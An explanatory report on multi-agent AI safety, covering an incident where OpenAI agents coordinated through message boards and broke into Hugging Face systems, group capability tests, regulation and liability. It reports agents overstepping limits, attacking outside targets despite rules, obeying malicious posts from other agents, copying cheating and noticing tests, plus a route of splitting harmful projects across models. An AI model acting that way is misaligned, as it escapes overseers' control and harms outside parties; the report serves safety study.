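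### Human attention

Somebody has to decide what to do about the alerts all these methods produce. OpenAI had several chances to act before the break-in. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem on July 5 didn't know the board existed. Repairs after that problem incidentally erased the board, and agents had built a new one by July 8. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had also raised an alert on June 27. On-call staff traced it to agents using a message board and decided the test didn't need to stop.

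More alerts wouldn't have helped much if people judged them the same way. OpenAI therefore now requires staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company wants shutdowns for severe problems to eventually be fully automatic.

A false alarm that nobody resolves in time now stops useful work. Half an hour is also a long time for a large group, since agents would have sent around 300 messages and files at the average rate during the incident. OpenAI hasn't yet reported how well the new rule works.

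Even a quick decision helps only if someone has the power to carry it out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that human oversight can be overloaded before people can intervene, and distinguishes three settings by who can act. A company that runs every agent can keep a full record and pause them all. When several organizations share a platform, each controls only its own agents and relies on agreed rules for the rest. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, so the methods above would need public infrastructure that mostly doesn't exist yet.

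## Do safety tests and rules cover what a group can do?

Safety tests and rules only partly cover what a group can do. OpenAI has tested a model's hacking ability with up to 64 agents working together, but its published results don't show how that ability changes with the number of agents. The threshold it was testing for also describes only what "the model" can do. Laws tend to focus on single models too, and it is unclear who would be liable for harm done by agents that belong to several owners.

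### What developers test now

AI companies publish a "system card" with each major model, describing how they tested it and what safeguards they added. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good place to look for tests of groups, because OpenAI judged that this model had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach it in either of two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. (OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, covers the same three kinds of dangerous ability as the earlier card: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.)

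Some of the evidence about Astra came from a group. In a lab test, OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and let it start up to 64 helpers. Experts supervised for safety but gave no advice. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some protections. A working attack on the official release took another 12 hours, and the attack on the operating system took no more than 12 hours.

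In practice, "the model" includes any helpers it starts, which is sensible because attackers could use helpers too. But OpenAI gives no result for a single agent on the same targets, so we can't tell whether the helpers changed the result or whether 640 of them would have achieved more. In the same month, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Group size may matter most for models that fall short of a threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, below Critical on the basis of automated tests. In one test, which required models to exploit recently disclosed software flaws, Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time and Sol at most 5.5%. If each of Sol's attempts had an independent 5.5% chance, seven attempts would succeed at least once 33% of the time, slightly better than Astra. If Sol always succeeds on the same few flaws, more attempts add nothing. Plotting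 Sol's success against the number of attempts would show which is closer to the truth.

The GPT-6 card does include some results for repeated runs. One biology test scores the consensus of 32 runs. On a reverse-engineering test, Astra solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one of four runs. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 9 out of 10 long attack scenarios at least once, although its average success rate was 59%. These figures give some indication of what groups of separate copies can do, but not of what the copies could do by communicating.

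Anthropic also tests the abilities of groups. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, it lists "multi-agent orchestration" among the abilities it tested. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% in a multi-agent system. The multi-agent system eliminated almost half of the failures, but groups usually use more tokens, and a single agent given as many tokens might also have scored higher.

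#### How agents respond to one another

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began testing whether its models seek out other agents and obey them. In one test, an agent has to browse the web without an internet connection, but it can use a message board where posts urge it to reveal private information or approve illicit access. The older GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the bad instructions in 52%. The figures were 27% and 0% for Astra, and 26% and 11% for GPT-6 Sol.

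Only one real agent takes part in this test. The other "agents" are posts written before it starts, so they can't answer questions, change their plans or copy what the tested agent does. The test can show whether an agent is easy to recruit, but not how hundreds of agents would develop a plan together. OpenAI also acknowledges that none of its measurements covers agents that contact one another while working for the same user in its coding tool, although it had seen this happen internally.

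The length of a test matters as well as the number of agents. On September 29, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that often delegate work to other agents. In one test, a dot had to respect changing limits over a series of tasks. OpenAI flagged it for overstepping in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of these violations was severe, but a shorter test would have missed many of them.

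Failures that are rare in a single agent can happen regularly in a large group. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises whose rules explicitly excluded internet access, and Astra still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. At that rate, about four in a group of a thousand agents would do the same, though with only two cases, the expected number could be anywhere from less than one to about 14. Astra often considered that the exercises might be simulated, so it might behave better in reality. But it might behave worse in a group, because Vaid found that agents copy one another's cheating.

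### What a group-level test would need

Testing the group alone isn't enough to find out what the group adds. A developer would need something like this:

| What to run | What the developer learns |
| --- | --- |
| Each model alone | Which member is best |
| The best model alone, with the group's whole budget | Whether a group beats spending more on one agent |
| Many agents without messages | How much comes from repeated attempts |
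| The same agents with messages | How much communication adds |
| Agents running on different models | Whether their strengths combine |

The developer would also have to repeat the group runs at several sizes.

Comparing a group with a single agent given the same compute helps developers choose safeguards against dangerous abilities, even though an attack does the same harm whether or not one agent could have carried it out. If one agent with a lot of compute does as well as the group, capping the number of agents will achieve little, and the developer should limit total compute or access instead.

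Mixed groups are harder to test thoroughly. There are 15,504 ways to choose five different models from a list of 20, before deciding how to arrange them. Kim and colleagues' statistical model, which predicts the best arrangement, might narrow the choice. A developer could also start with the combinations that seem most dangerous, such as a very capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't. The weaker model could break a harmful project into innocent-looking questions and send them to the stronger one. OpenAI already considers a version of this risk, in which a user combines individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

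The number of tasks and the amount of time these tests require are a serious problem. A developer could need about 1,600 tasks in each condition to have a good chance of telling a 55% success rate from a 50% one. The browser test took 41 hours to produce one result. Tests of the most dangerous abilities will therefore rest on a few cases, and developers will have to study the effect of group size on quicker tasks and hope that it also holds for the dangerous ones.

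Agents may also notice that they are in a test. In simulated coding work, OpenAI found signs of this in 9.6% of Astra's runs, compared with 0.76% of the original runs by a mix of models. If ten agents each had an independent 9.6% chance of noticing, at least one would notice 64% of the time and could tell the others.

#### Estimating groups too large to test

Few developers can afford to test 10,000 agents on every dangerous task, so most would have to extrapolate from smaller groups. Suppose a developer tests groups of 1 to 16 agents on 100 tasks. The table shows success rates in percent under two hypothetical curves. In the first, every doubling of the group adds 5 percentage points. In the second, success levels off toward 50%, following $50 - 40n^{-0.2}$ for $n$ agents.

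| Number of agents | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady gain | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 76 |
| Leveling off | 10 | 15 | 20 | 24 | 27 | 33 | 44 |

The two curves differ by at most 3 percentage points for groups of up to 16 agents. With 100 tasks, the developer couldn't tell them apart, because the standard error is almost 5 points when the success rate is near 30%. But one curve predicts that 10,000 agents will succeed on 76% of the tasks, while the other predicts 44%. Testing groups of 64 agents would make the curves somewhat easier to tell apart.

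Performance might not change smoothly with group size. Kim and colleagues found that groups whose agents all ran the same model did best with seven agents and got worse after that. Some abilities might appear only once a group is large enough for a few agents to specialize in coordinating the rest. An estimate for 10,000 agents based on groups of 16 therefore deserves little weight. A cautious developer could instead limit customers to groups no larger than the largest it has tested.

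### Is the group more than separate agents?

An overseer may want to know whether the members of a group are coordinating, for instance when they are supposed to be working independently, but a success rate doesn't show this. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) developed tests for coordination that need only a record of what each agent did.

The experiment is the number game described at the start, in which ten agents each propose a number and learn only whether the sum is too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many players there are. Agents that all behave alike do badly, because some have to change their numbers while others keep theirs. If the sum is one too low and all ten add one, it will be nine too high.

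One of the tests compares how well the group as a whole predicts its own future with how well its members do separately. Let $V_t$ be the group's error in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ the guess of agent $k$, measured from an equal share of the target. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity carries about another. The score is

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

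For a simpler example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the group's state is whether their choices match. If the state carries over to the next round, it gives one bit of information about the future, while either agent's choice alone gives none, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1. If instead both agents always make the same choice, and that choice is the group's state, each agent's choice alone gives the whole bit, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1.

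A positive score can also arise without any coordination. If ten strangers each change their spending slowly, today's total predicts tomorrow's total well, though no one person's spending does. So Riedl compares the real scores with scores from scrambled records. One kind of scrambling breaks the link between each agent and its own guesses. Another preserves each agent's habits but shifts the agents' records in time relative to one another, so they no longer line up.

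Riedl ran 600 games with GPT-4.1. A third of the groups had plain instructions, a third had agents with personas, and a third had personas plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. All three kinds of group showed synergy by this measure. But the guesses of three agents together carried information about where the group was heading only in the third kind, where agents also settled into the most distinct roles. None of these differences significantly affected how often groups found the target.

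The test isn't ready to judge a particular group. Only about 3.5% of individual games gave a significant result at the 5% level, while a well-calibrated test should give about 5% by chance alone. The combined result was highly significant, so the evidence seems to be a slight tendency across many games. Riedl also says the experiment doesn't test whether a group beats one agent. A single agent could easily find the target by repeatedly halving the range.

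Two side results are relevant to group-level testing. Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length, sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning while trying to reconcile its own search with the group's confusing feedback, a problem that might never appear when it works alone. Riedl also ran 7,150 preliminary games with groups of 3 to 15. According to the fitted curve, each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8%, which would leave a group of 15 with 37% of the odds of a group of three. But Riedl chose groups of ten for the main experiment because they appeared to have the most difficulty, so the curve and the raw results seem inconsistent about which size is worst, even within the tested range.

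### Laws about models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The law covers "frontier models", which take more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident, involving such a model, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage.

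The law would presumably cover a thousand copies of one frontier model, since each copy is a frontier model. It should also cover specialized versions of a frontier model, because it includes the original training when counting operations. It would not cover two hundred small models that each took $10^{24}$ operations to train, although their training took $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations in total. How much this matters depends on whether groups of small models can become as dangerous as one large model, which nobody has settled.

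The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closer to covering groups. Companies can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems as possible sources of large-scale risk. It also mentions a model's access to other AI systems and the ability to run many copies in parallel. A developer that follows the code therefore has reason to consider groups. But the duties fall on the company that provides each model, and a group might contain agents from several companies.

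The Hugging Face incident has led to calls for stricter rules. In *Why ‘AI swarms’ have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (Wright, 2026), the technology commentator Carmi Levy calls what has happened so far "fairly benign" and worries more about what people with bad intentions will do later. Levy also says, wrongly, that nobody's systems are really being broken into; OpenAI's agents did break into other companies' systems. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, told Wright that the models' ability is new, though the concern isn't.

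### General ability spread over many agents

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that rules should cover networks of agents as well as individual models. It suggests that general intelligence might first appear as a patchwork of specialized agents, largely for economic reasons. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper, specialized agents and software that sends each task to the right one. Shared standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other make this easier.

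The change could be gradual, as agents with new skills join the network, or sudden, if someone introduces a much better orchestrator. A sudden change would be easy to miss, because developers usually run safety tests when they release a new model, and no model would have changed.

*Distributional AGI Safety* gives the example of a financial report that takes four agents to produce. One searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyzes them with code, and an orchestrator writes the summary. The paper treats this as an ability that no single agent has, but that is only because each agent has different tools. When Kim and colleagues gave their single agents all the tools, groups still did better on financial tasks but had no advantage on average. General ability may well arrive in a single model first.

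A patchwork with general intelligence would be hard to recognize. The researchers suggest watching for groups that, over a wide range of subjects, routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone. They would also track how quickly new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and look for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. Only whoever runs the network could collect most of this data, and nobody runs the open internet.

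*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of defense: the design of the market in which agents trade services, basic safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market would be fully or partly cut off from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and people would check their output before it affected the real world. These checks could easily overwhelm the people doing them. A business that can use its agents only inside a closed market may also prefer a less safe alternative.

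As with panels of AI judges, the layers help most if they fail in different ways, so a system shouldn't have several that rely on similar AI models.

#### The case for starting with single models

Single models are still the natural place to start. A developer can test a model before release, repeat the test and retrain the model if it fails. Customers combine models into groups after release, in more ways than anyone could test in advance.

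Vaid's results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that a group's behavior also depends heavily on its members. Making each agent better at refusing bad ideas is probably the easiest way to protect the group too, and *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends it alongside its other measures.

These points don't justify testing only single models. A reasonable compromise would be to use single-model tests to decide which models to test in groups. If a model fails a dangerous task thousands of times and makes no partial progress, testing large groups of it is a low priority. If it succeeds 5% of the time, as GPT-6 Sol did on recent software flaws, the developer should find out what a group can do before deciding which safeguards the model needs.

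### Who answers for the group?

When one company runs all the agents, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident, that company is an obvious candidate for responsibility. Responsibility is harder to assign when the agents have several owners. Suppose one company's agent collects email addresses, a second company's agent writes a message, and a third's sends it to a million people, who lose money because the message is misleading. Each agent did something ordinary, and none of the companies planned the result.

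The philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the theory of group agency, discusses such problems with Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*. (Matija Franklin also co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*.) List thinks that some groups, such as companies and states, are agents in their own right. A group has to meet three conditions:

1. It has a representation of its environment.
2. It has goals.
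3. It can interact with its environment to pursue those goals.

A crowd moving through a public square is not a group agent, even though it may have properties that no individual has. A majority vote among three models probably isn't one either, because a rule for counting answers has no goals. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes are a better candidate. They had a goal and a shared record of their progress, and they could run code and search for information. OpenAI gave them the goal, but that doesn't rule them out, because founders also give companies their goals.

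List says that both companies and AI systems can create responsibility gaps, where harm can't be traced to any particular person's actions or omissions. The law fills part of this gap for companies by holding the company itself liable. Even if no employee, manager or director is personally at fault, the company may have to pay compensation, and in some countries it can also be held criminally liable. List regards companies as a template for thinking about AI, but told Franklin and Rachman that not everything about companies necessarily applies to AI.

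Punishment doesn't carry over easily from companies to groups of AI agents. A court can take a company's assets, but a group of agents normally has none. Shutting the agents down would compensate nobody and may not deter the next group, which could consist of new copies with no memory of what happened.

The simplest solution is to make the owners pay. In the example of the misleading message, a law could let victims recover the full amount from any of the three companies, without having to work out which agent was most at fault. The companies would then have to divide the bill among themselves. The drawback is that a company might have to pay for harm it could hardly have foreseen, and might keep its agents away from other companies' agents altogether.

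Another option is to treat the group as a legal person, like a company. Argentina's government is considering legal status for companies run by AI, as Franklin mentions in the interview. Legal status would give victims somebody to sue, but it could also protect the people behind the group, since a company's owners usually lose only what they invested. If a group with $10,000 does $10 million of damage, its victims could recover at most 0.1% of their losses from it. A business could run its riskiest work through a group that holds almost no money, unless the law required the group to have enough money or insurance to cover the harm it might do.
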